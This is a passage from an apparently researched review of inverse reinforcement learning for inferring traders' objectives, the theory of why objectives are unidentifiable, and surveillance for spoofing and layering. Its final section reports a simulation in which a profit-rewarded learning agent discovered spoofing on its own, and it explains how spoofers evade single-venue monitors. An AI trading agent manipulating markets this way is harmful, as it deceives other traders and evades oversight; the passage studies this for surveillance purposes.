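Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, had even less to check their results against, because their data did not identify individual traders. They used trades and best quotes for 42 stocks on the Johannesburg exchange in November 2012. They conjectured that fast and slow traders respond differently to the same conditions. To test this, they divided the month into periods of 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes and grouped periods with similar changes in price, spread, volume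 and the balance of orders into states. They recorded the action in each period as "buy" if the average price rose and "sell" if it fell. They then inferred a reward for each state with the maximum-entropy method.

The sign of the reward depended on the time scale for some market conditions. A state with many more buy orders than sell orders and a narrowing spread, for example, had a positive reward over five minutes and a negative one over longer periods. It is hard to say whose reward this is, because every trade has a buyer and a seller, and a rising price does not mean traders as a group decided to buy. The change in price also helps define the state, so the state and the action are partly the same measurement. Hendricks and colleagues described the result as the "effective" reward function of an aggregate, and acknowledged that it was difficult to explain without knowing the ground truth.

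### Simulations with a known reward function

An experimenter who writes the reward function and trains a program to pursue it knows the true reward. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach in a small simulated order book with one bid price and one ask price. At each step, three simple programs each place one order on either side. An expert agent, whose reward the researchers want to infer, then chooses how many orders to trade against on each side. The state consists of the volume at the bid, the volume at the ask and the expert's inventory, which can range from −5 to 5. A session lasts five steps, or fewer if the expert exceeds its inventory limit.

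They gave the expert one of two rewards. The linear reward is the number of orders the expert trades against, which they call hits. The exponential reward also takes account of risk:

r = 1 − exp(−α × (hits − β × |inventory|)).

Here α sets how quickly extra hits lose their value, and β is the penalty for each unit of inventory. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, two hits with no inventory earn 0.86, and a third hit raises this only to 0.95. Two hits with an inventory of 4 earn nothing.

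The researchers tested three methods on between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations: the maximum-entropy method with a linear reward, Gaussian processes, and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. All three did fairly well when the true reward was linear. When it was exponential, the two flexible methods did significantly better than the linear one, and the neural network did best as the number of demonstrations grew.

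Even here, the researchers judged the inferred rewards by the trading they led to, not by how close they were to the true ones. They worked out the best policy for the inferred reward, ran it in the simulated market, and calculated how much less true reward it earned than the expert's policy. They explain that a direct comparison could be misleading because different reward functions could have produced the same behaviour. For example, an inferred reward that gave twice the reward for every hit would lead to the same best policy and show no loss. Their measure is fair for judging whether a method can trade as the expert does, but a method can score perfectly with a reward function that would lead to different behaviour in another market.

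The inference was also easier than it would be in a real market. The researchers could calculate the exact probability of every transition, and they knew which three variables the expert used. An outside observer has to estimate the probabilities and guess the variables.

In *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a more realistic artificial market from sixty trading days of order-book data for Tencent shares in Hong Kong, from January to March 2018. One neural network compressed each run of ten order-book updates into 12 numbers, and another predicted how those numbers would change after each action. They trained three expert traders in this market, each with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recorded 100 runs of 1,000 steps from each trader.

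They then applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to produce trades and another to distinguish those trades from the expert's. The method derives a reward from the second network's output, and the first network learns to maximize it. For comparison, they ran a related method that imitates the expert but is not designed to recover a reward that stays valid when the market changes. They tested the resulting policies in a model market run on data from the following April.

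| Expert's training algorithm | Expert's return | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double deep Q-network | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning beat plain imitation for all three experts, although it recovered only about half of the two better experts' returns. Roa-Vicens and colleagues attribute its lead to rewards that remain valid when the market changes. That may be right, but the method could also just be better at imitation. To separate the two explanations, they could have trained a new agent in the April market using only the inferred reward.

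The three experts learned in the same artificial market, which generated rewards for all of them in the same way, so a method that recovers objectives should infer equivalent rewards from all three. The researchers compared the returns but not the inferred reward functions, so they did not test this. The policy-gradient expert earned less than a third as much as the actor-critic expert. An observer who assumed that both were near-optimal could easily conclude that they had different objectives, when one was just worse at trading.

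### Sorting and imitation since 2025

Newer studies show that an observer can sort trading activity without inferring rewards. *ClusterLOB* (2025) groups individual orders by their measurable features and then labels the groups as directional, opportunistic or market-making. *Know Your Intent* (2025) uses several language-model agents to assign intents to transactions on blockchain markets, choosing from a taxonomy that the researchers had drawn up. This method did better than earlier ones, but it can only assign intents that are already in the taxonomy.

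*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) examines how accurately one can sort investors when the data identify each account. Because real data still typically come without true labels, the study uses an artificial order book in which the type of agent that placed each order is known. Yang, Paddrik and colleagues used the same solution in 2012.

In a 2025 chapter, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, advised trading venues to apply inverse reinforcement learning "to infer trader intent from order flow". The experiments on real accounts do not support that much confidence, because none of them tested an inferred intent against evidence of the trader's real intent. They do show that a venue could recognise a familiar account or type of account, which might help it decide which accounts to investigate.

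Other researchers use similar methods to build better trading programs. In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) blend the decisions of several expert strategies into a set of artificial demonstrations, giving more weight to strategies with higher returns relative to their risk. A program learns to imitate these demonstrations, then improves by trading for profit, with a limit on how far its portfolio may fall from its peak. The program outperformed classical trading rules and other recent learning methods on American, British, Indian and Taiwanese shares.

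These results provide little information about the experts' objectives, which Orra and colleagues did not aim to reveal. The blend does not correspond to any actual trader, so neither does any reward inferred from it. The reward also measures only how closely the program's decisions resemble the experts'. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a decision came from the program rather than the experts, and the program receives a reward of −log D. If the program learned to imitate the blend perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than D = ½ for every decision. The reward would then be −log ½ ≈ 0.69 whatever the program did, and would contain no information about what the experts preferred.

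*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes using inverse reinforcement learning to populate a simulated market with lifelike traders, a procedure it labels "untested". One version sets the initial reward function by fitting it to the traders' realised profits, so it starts from the assumption that they want profit.

### Recovering a few numbers

Researchers can get closer to an objective if they assume most of it in advance. Suppose an investor divides her savings between shares and cash that earns nothing. An observer assumes that she maximises her expected return minus λ times its variance, where λ measures her dislike of risk. If she puts a fraction w into shares with expected return m and variance v, she is maximising

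wm − λw²v,

and her best choice is w = m ÷ (2λv). If m is 6%, v is 0.04 and she holds half her savings in shares, then λ = 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 0.04) = 1.5.

The record now gives a single value of λ, but only because the observer has assumed what return the investor expects and why she chose that holding. If she expects shares to return 4%, the same holding implies that λ is 1. If she holds half in shares because that is her pension plan's default, the formula still gives 1.5, although she never weighed risk against return.

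Several financial models infer an investor's reward function from trading data. *The QLBS Q-Learner Goes NuQLear* (2018) does this for options, with the form of the reward fixed so that only one parameter has to be found. *G-Learner and GIRL* (2020) extends the approach to retirement savers and holders of brokerage accounts, using their past positions, deposits and withdrawals. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) sets out the resulting algorithm, which starts with trial values for the reward parameters, computes the policy they imply, calculates how probable that policy makes the observed decisions, and adjusts the values. The analyst has to supply the investor's discount factor and risk aversion at the start, although many people would count both as part of the investor's objective.

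*Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) describes a method that estimates three numbers from an investor's holdings: her risk aversion, her sensitivity to trading costs, and the penalty she attaches to companies with poor environmental, social or governance records. The researchers applied it to computer-generated investors whose true values they had set, so they could measure how accurately the method recovered them. This test can't show whether actual investors have objectives of that form.

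*Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) comes closest to recovering an objective from real people. Qian and Yu studied a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post and accept offers at any time. They tried to infer each trader's private valuation, which is what the good is worth to that trader. First they trained a model on past bids and offers to imitate individual traders, and filled simulated markets with these imitations. Then they placed a learning agent in the markets to learn how someone maximising a risk-sensitive utility would trade. Finally, they searched for the valuations and attitudes to risk that best explained the real data.

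They report significantly smaller errors in inferring real human valuations. Measuring these errors requires the true valuations, which the organisers of experimental markets usually assign to participants beforehand. An observer of an ordinary market doesn't have them. A valuation is also only one part of an objective. The model assumed that each participant was trying to gain as much as possible, allowing for risk.

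Researchers who don't know the true values can still test their estimates by forecasting. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) infers payoffs under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium, meaning that no participant could gain by changing strategy alone. Its method predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. This is some evidence for the model, but different payoffs might have predicted the prices equally well.

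Asking investors would not necessarily reveal their risk aversion. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) notes that investors often do not know their own "true" risk aversion, because they may not base their decisions on a formula like the one above. In that case, λ summarises what an investor did, and there may be no true value for the observer to recover.

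## The view that no record fixes a single objective

Theorists of identifiability study how much of an objective an observer can recover without assuming most of it in advance. They usually assume the observer knows more than any regulator does, including the agent's exact policy and the true probabilities of each action's outcomes. Even then, infinitely many reward functions fit that policy. Some of their differences are trivial, but others would change what an observer concludes about the agent.

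### Indifference and units

An agent with the same reward in every state has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more observation can't rule out such a reward, because it fits any behaviour in any setting. An indifferent agent might happen to trade exactly like one that wants profit, so an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would misjudge some that want profit. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to be right only about agents that want something.

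This argument needs a perfect optimiser, because under the noisy-choice model an indifferent agent takes all its actions equally often.

Amin and Singh also show that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change a perfect optimiser's behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

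### Moving a reward through time

Suppose a trader buys a share at $100, sees the price reach $103 and sells at $105. One reward function counts only realised profit, so she gets nothing at $103 and 5 at the sale. Another counts every change in the value of what she holds, so she gets 3 and then 2. If she doesn't discount future rewards, both add up to 5. Their totals are also equal for every other way she could have traded the share, provided she always sells before the session ends, so both reward functions lead to the same trades.

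This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to each state. If an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is the paper profit on the open position. Φ is 0 when she buys, 3 when the price reaches $103, and 0 again after the sale. The reward for the first step changes from 0 to 0 + 3 − 0 = 3, and the reward for the second step changes from 5 to 5 + 0 − 3 = 2.

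To see why shaping never affects behaviour, add up the extra terms over a whole run, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) and a final term remain. The final term approaches zero over a long run if γ is below 1. The trader doesn't discount, but her final term is zero because she ends with no position. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where she started, it adds the same amount to every policy's total and doesn't change their ranking.

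Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. They use a version of the noisy-choice model in which the agent also values keeping its actions varied. The observer can choose any function v that assigns a long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward function then fits both v and the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that may follow).

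The trader sells her surplus 88% of the time and holds it 12% of the time, with β at 0.2 per dollar and γ at 0.9. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of −$0.64 for selling and −$10.60 for holding, so the immediate reward for holding is about $10 lower. But if v makes having no inventory worth about $11 more than having a surplus, the two immediate rewards are equal, and she prefers selling only for its later benefits. An observer can infer the total value of each action from her choices, but not how much of that value is immediate.

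The same problem arises in every state. In the E-mini model of Yang and colleagues, a reward function has 5,346 values, one for each state-action pair. A noisy trader's policy determines at most 5,103 of them, so the observer can freely choose at least 243, one per state.

### Objectives and ways of planning

So far the observer has known how the trader turns her objective into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function fit the data if together they produce the observed policy.

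Any reward function fits the observed policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. With this planner, the market maker would post the same bids and offers whether she wanted profit, losses or something unrelated to trading.

One could object that such a planner is contrived, and that an observer should prefer simple explanations. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and they describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

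- The agent wants nothing, so its reward is always zero, and its planner returns the observed policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does in each state and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it perfectly minimises the opposite of what it seems to want.

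Each pair needs a program that writes out the policy, plus a line or two of code. No other pair can be much shorter, because a program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy once somebody adds the instruction to run the planner on the reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. (One could invent a programming language in which a sensible explanation had a one-letter name, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds in any reasonable language.)

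A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to separate what she wanted from where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this bias, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine, and people disagree about such judgements. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with such examples.

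The conjecture is less convincing for a simple trading program, because "maximise profit" might be the shortest description of everything the program does. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, but only tied with the degenerate pairs.

If a planner p and a reward function R fit the data, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before passing it to p. A trader who wants profit and pursues it well behaves exactly like a trader who wants losses and pursues them as badly as possible. The programs describing the two traders differ by only two minus signs, so they are nearly the same length. The traders would also behave alike in every other market, so watching them elsewhere wouldn't tell them apart.

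Observers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what agents are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. People make such assumptions constantly and often make the same ones. Anybody who dismisses the loss-seeking trader is probably relying on the knowledge that firms build trading programs to make money and test whether they do. That is a good reason, but it can't be found in a list of orders. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let observers infer the rest.

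### When the observer's assumptions are slightly wrong

The noisy-choice model is one way to supply the missing assumption, because it fixes the planner, but no such model describes a real trader exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how wrong the inferred reward function can be when the model is almost right. They measured the error by comparing how the true and inferred reward functions rank all possible policies. The error is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are largely unrelated.

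A mistake about the noise level is harmless. An observer who thinks the trader is twice as careful as she is will infer rewards half as large, but the ranking of policies won't change.

Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. Suppose the trader can close her position now, or hold it for one step and then close it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 finds a reward function that fits her trades. He could add $990 to the reward for holding and subtract $1,000 from the reward for the later close. At 0.99, the later $1,000 is worth $990, so the two changes cancel and the new function fits just as well. But if she actually discounts at 0.98, the later $1,000 is worth only $980, and the new function makes holding worth an extra $10. With amounts a hundred times larger, the extra would be $1,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove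 that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

They prove the same for the transitions. Suppose the trader places an order that has a 50% chance of trading before her next decision. One reward function gives her $1,000 if it trades and −$990 if it doesn't, and another gives her −$990 if it trades and $1,000 if it doesn't. Both make the order worth $5 on average, so an observer who believes the chance is 50% can't tell which function she has. If the true chance is 51%, the order is worth about $25 under the first function and about −$15 under the second.

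Observers also have to estimate the policy from a finite record. A trader who very slightly prefers selling might sell 50.1% of the time, and one who very slightly prefers holding might sell 49.9% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a small sampling error could lead an observer to mistake one for the other. Assuming that preferences are never slight doesn't help, because large numbers in a reward function can cancel through shaping and leave only a slight preference for one action.

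These theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if one of them is as implausible as a $990 reward for holding a share followed by a $1,000 penalty for selling it. Errors can be much smaller when less of the objective is unknown. For the market maker in the earlier example, only the charge for carrying inventory was unknown, and doubling the assumed wait at most halved the estimate. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided the true one remains a candidate.

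Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021 in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. They also prove that if the observer only wants to know which policy would serve the trader best under present conditions, the noisy-choice model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the trader tries every action sometimes and takes the best one most often.

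### Watching one objective under several conditions

An observer can resolve some of the ambiguity by seeing the agent pursue the same objective in different circumstances. The two reward functions for the trader who sold at $105 lead to the same trades only because she doesn't discount future rewards. Suppose her discount factor is 0.9, the price is $103, and she knows it will be $103.20 at the next step. If she counts only realised profit, selling now earns 3 and waiting earns 0.9 × 3.20 = 2.88, so she sells. If she counts changes in value, she has already received the reward of 3. Selling now adds nothing and waiting adds 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, so she waits. An observer who had seen her trade both with and without discounting could tell which reward function was hers.

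Cao and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. Each combination of discount factor and transitions has its own family of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged. A wrong reward function can fit the behaviour in both settings only if it differs from the true one by terms that belong to both families. If the only such terms are constants, the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the observer knows both discount factors and both sets of transitions, and that the agents share a reward function and follow the noisy-choice model.

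Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. The observer writes one equation for each combination of state and action, with two unknowns per state, and counts how many are independent. With n states, identification up to a constant requires 2n − 1 independent equations. For the E-mini model, this would mean 485 independent equations out of 5,346.

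Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. The observer first gives the agent choices between pairs of states, eliminating half of the candidates each time until the best one remains, and finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best state, that state's reward lies 70% of the way from worst to best. For 243 states, about 23 experiments would determine every reward to within 1% of the range.

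Amin and Singh call this much control over an agent's surroundings unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that takes the shortest route to square x might also value square y, which lies on the way. To find out, the observer can add walls that make x much harder to reach than y and see where the agent goes. In tests on mazes of 100 squares, the true reward was 10 for one square, 1 for five others and 0 for the rest. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

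The theorem of Cao and colleagues requires the observer to know the agent's discount factor, which observers rarely do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits all of the experts or exactly one does, and it may be the wrong one. In the second case, the observer would have no sign that the discount factors were wrong. In the paper's experiments, having more than two experts usually helped, because only a small set of discount factors could then explain everyone's behaviour.

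### Would one trader in a changing market be enough?

Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert who adapts to a changing environment could replace several experts, and they mention finance, where conditions change constantly. For a trader, this would require at least four things. Her objective has to stay the same when the market changes. She needs time to adapt, or the observer will mistake old habits for new choices. The observer has to know what she expected each action to lead to, both before and after the change. And the change has to affect the results of her actions.

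The requirement that an agent's objective stay stable often isn't met when stability would be most useful. A crisis changes the market greatly, but it may also lead a firm to cut its traders' risk limits in the same week. If a market maker then sells her inventory sooner, the observer can't tell whether she is responding to the market or to the lower limits.

Many market changes also leave the effects of her actions unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what the agent does, then observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the reward function. They give stock market fluctuations as an example. Suppose the trader receives an extra reward whenever the market falls. If she can't influence the market, she receives this reward whatever she does, so her orders don't reveal it. A change in volatility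 wouldn't reveal it either.

Rolland and colleagues demonstrated this with a 400-state model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. Identifying the reward required 799 independent equations, but two firms facing different volatility provided only 552. The researchers could recover the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, because that assumption ruled out most other objectives.

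Changes in how quickly orders trade would be more informative, because they alter what happens after the agent posts an offer. But the two conditions would have to differ substantially. If they are similar, many of the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated transitions can produce large errors in the inferred reward. With 22 actions, the safety margin of Rolland and colleagues requires the equations' distance from redundancy to exceed about 6.6 times the estimation error.

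Changes in discounting are unlikely to help identify the objectives of fast traders. If the annual interest rate rises from 3% to 5%, the value today of a dollar tomorrow falls by about 0.005 cents. A market maker who holds shares for a few minutes has no reason to trade differently.

A daily deadline is more promising. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent has a fixed deadline, a reward function that doesn't change over time, and a known reward at the end, an observer can sometimes identify the reward function from how the policy changes as the deadline approaches. A market maker who must clear her inventory by the close faces such a deadline every day. The observer would need many days of data to estimate her policy at each time of day, and her actions would need to have sufficiently varied effects on the states she passes through. Exogenous variables violate that last condition because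 her actions don't affect them, so the observer couldn't identify her preferences about the general level of the market.

None of these methods answers Armstrong and Mindermann. They all assume a particular planner, and the mirror-image trader would pass every test.

### Which ambiguities matter to a monitor

Somebody monitoring a trader may not need a unique reward function. Skalse and Abate show that, if the noisy-choice model is correct, all the reward functions that fit a policy rank every other policy in the same order, as long as the discount factor and transitions stay the same. The monitor could then use any of them to work out whether the trader would gain from trading differently. If the trader is a perfect optimiser, the reward functions that fit agree on which policies are best but may rank the rest differently.

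| Ambiguity | Harmless while | Matters when |
|---|---|---|
| Units of reward | The monitor studies one trader's choices | The monitor compares how strongly two traders want something |
| When a reward arrives (shaping) | The discount factor stays the same | The trader becomes more or less patient |
| Which outcome of an action brings the reward | The outcomes keep the same probabilities | Orders start to trade more or less often |
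| Rewards for events outside the trader's control | The events stay outside her control | She becomes able to influence them |
| An objective or a fixed habit | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change and only an agent with an objective adapts |
| An objective or its mirror image | The monitor only wants a forecast | The monitor has to decide what she was trying to do |

Differences in shaping, or in how reward is divided between outcomes, can matter a great deal after even a slight change in conditions. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders after such a change, which limits how well an inferred objective predicts new behaviour.

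The mirror image leads to the same forecasts as the sensible explanation under all conditions, so a risk manager can ignore it. It matters to an investigator who has to establish a trader's purpose, although common sense about how people and firms behave will usually be enough to dismiss it.

Rewards for events outside the trader's control may deserve more attention from a monitor than they get in the theory. A small trader who would benefit from a lower price, perhaps because of a bet on another market, may place the same orders as one who wouldn't. If both later manage enough money to move the price, only the first has a reason to push it down, and a monitor couldn't have predicted this from their earlier orders.

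## The view that surveillance should test conduct and leave the objective open

A monitor can see that a trader's orders mislead other people without knowing her reward function. A profit-seeking trader and her loss-seeking mirror image place the same orders and do the same damage. On this view, supervisors should therefore define harmful conduct, search the transaction record for it, and leave the trader's objective open.

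Supervisors may have no alternative to testing conduct when the traders are AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents represent the world in ways people can't interpret, so nobody can fully state an agent's objectives in human terms or verify them from the outside. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Even if he is right, supervisors can still check what the agent does.

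### From orders to alerts

A surveillance system usually starts from a record that links each order to an account. It rebuilds the order book at each moment so that it can compare an order with the quantity waiting at nearby prices. It then groups each account's orders, cancellations and trades into short episodes and raises an alert if an episode matches one of a set of rules.

An analyst then looks at the episode, the account's usual business and the news that day, and may ask the broker for an explanation. The analyst either closes the alert or passes it to investigators, who can demand inside evidence. In the European Union, trading venues and brokers must report reasonable suspicions of manipulation to the regulator.

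Neela (2026) calls this "triage rather than accusation" in *AIMM-X*, which describes one such system. The system uses only daily prices, volumes and stand-ins for public attention, and it flagged 233 periods in 24 shares during 2024. Analysts would therefore have about ten periods per share to review each year. Neela had no list of periods known to contain manipulation, so the result does not show how much manipulation they would find.

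A gate checks each order before it reaches the order book and can reject it, while a detector searches the record afterwards. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated order book to test both kinds of control on trading agents.

### What the rules look for

The rules in the simulator cover three main patterns. In the simplest, an account posts a large order, trades on the opposite side, and then cancels the large order. Suppose about 10 lots usually wait at the best bid. An account bids for 40 lots just below it, sells 2 lots, and cancels the bid. The large bid may have made other traders expect a rise and pay more for the 2 lots. But a market maker might do the same while updating her quotes. The rule reduces such false alerts by ignoring bids of ordinary size and bids that have already partly traded.

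Another pattern, called layering, involves orders at several prices on one side of the book. The rule raises an alert if an account has orders waiting at three or more prices, trades on the other side, and then cancels the waiting orders, even if none of them is large. A related rule adds up smaller orders near the best price. Market makers also post orders at several prices, so layering on its own is weak evidence.

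The third pattern is a self-match, in which the same account is both the buyer and the seller. Ownership doesn't change, but the public feed shows a trade, so a manipulator could use self-matches to make a quiet market look busy. A firm can also match with itself by accident if it forgets an order it posted earlier.

Nandi and colleagues state that their patterns "do not estimate intent" and are not a complete legal test. They chose the size limits and time windows themselves. Front-running needs a different kind of test, because it depends on what the trader knew about somebody else's order.

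### Detectors that go beyond fixed rules

Fixed rules need thresholds, and the law doesn't supply them. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) write in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* that it is unclear how spoofing differs quantitatively from legitimate strategies. A spoofer may also spread orders across brokers and venues, so nobody watching a single venue sees the whole pattern.

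Their own method compares the balance of buy and sell orders just before a market order with the balance just after, and doesn't need to know who placed each order. If somebody has spoofed the book, the balance tilts before the trade and returns to normal once the false orders disappear. The method tests whether the tilt is closer to the market's usual behaviour or to what a profitable spoofing strategy would produce.

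Tao and colleagues use a small example to show when spoofing would be profitable. A trader wants two shares, and the cheapest on offer cost $10 and $11, so buying now costs $21. If she waits, both prices will rise by $1 or both will fall by $1, with equal probability, so she would pay $23 or $19, an average of $21. Suppose a false sell order would reduce the chance of a rise to 40%. The average cost falls to $20.60. But the false order might trade, and she would then have to buy back the share at a loss of $1. If the chance of this is 10%, her expected cost is $20.70 and the false order saves her 30 cents. If the chance is 50%, her expected cost is $21.10 and she does better without it.

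The method in Fabre and Challet's *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) likewise tests whether a posted order would pay off for a spoofer. The test depends on the market and the order, and requires no theory of the trader. An honest order and a false one of the same size, placed at the same price and moment, should therefore get the same result. The method can help analysts decide which orders to examine first, but it can't establish why somebody placed an order.

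A learned detector sets its thresholds from examples, so it needs examples of manipulation. Do and Putniņš (2023) used prosecuted cases in *Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets*. These cases are valuable because a regulator or court has examined them, often with inside evidence, but there are few of them. *Spoofing under US and UK law*, an undated guide from the law firm Milbank, counts 15 American criminal cases over spoofing in derivatives since a specific ban took effect in 2011, and 61 civil actions by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Prosecuted cases are also not a random sample, so a detector trained on them learns to recognise the kinds of manipulation that regulators already catch.

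Other researchers create their own examples of manipulation. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) inserted artificial episodes into Nasdaq records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from 2 January 2015. One neural network summarised the five best prices on each side of the order book. Another was trained to describe manipulated episodes similarly to each other and differently from normal ones. The best version found 95.2% of the manipulated episodes, and 40.2% of its alerts were correct. Without these two additions, the system found 73.3%, and 23.8% of its alerts were correct.

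This is a clear improvement, but the test was artificial. The detector had to recognise only the forms of manipulation that the researchers had inserted. The other traders in the 2015 data also could not respond to orders added afterwards, so the inserted episodes lack the reaction a real spoofer tries to produce.

### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000,000 account-days (an account-day is one account's activity on one day), and 100 of them contain manipulation. The detector catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

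| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or about one in 106. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take an analyst more than 2,500 hours. The detector is still useful, because without it the analyst would have to review 10,000 account-days to find one case. But an alert on its own is far too weak to justify a penalty.

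The same arithmetic applies to Lin and Yang's detector. In a test set the researchers had filled with manipulation, 40.2% of its alerts were correct. If manipulation were a tenth as common and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 6% would be correct.

For half of the alerts in the table to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate account-day in 10,500. At least one detector has achieved a lower false-alert rate in a simulation. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, the computer scientist David Byrd (2022) trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. On test data, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alerts among roughly 505,000 honest sequences, or one in 14,000. However, versions of a single hand-written program produced all the spoofing in the training and test data, and real manipulators vary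 more.

False alerts also tend to fall on the same accounts. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on seven features of an account's activity, including what share of its orders it cancelled and how soon. It flagged none of 400 sessions by four types of legitimate trader, but 15 of 100 sessions by a fifth type, a large market maker that often replaced its quotes. If each session were a trading day and the alerts were independent, such a market maker would have a 96% chance of at least one false alert in a 20-day month.

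Analysts can't treat repeated alerts from the same detector as independent evidence. An account that triggers the detector three times in a month may belong to a persistent manipulator, or to a business whose normal trading resembles the pattern it detects. Ignoring alerts about known market makers would save time but also make it easier for them to manipulate prices.

### Learning agents without bad intentions

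Supporters of the surveillance view can accept these error rates, since they use alerts to decide where to look. Their best argument for leaving the objective open comes from trading programs that manipulate or collude even though nobody intended them to.

Byrd placed a learning agent in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, ten of which were fast traders that predicted prices from the orders waiting in the book. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates those estimates from experience. Its reward was its realised profit, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. It could buy at the market price, post bids slightly below the best bid, cancel them, sell its shares, or do nothing. Byrd did not reward spoofing or show the agent any examples of it.

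| Trader | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | $517 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent that cannot post or cancel bids | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent with every action | $61,764 | 0.755 |
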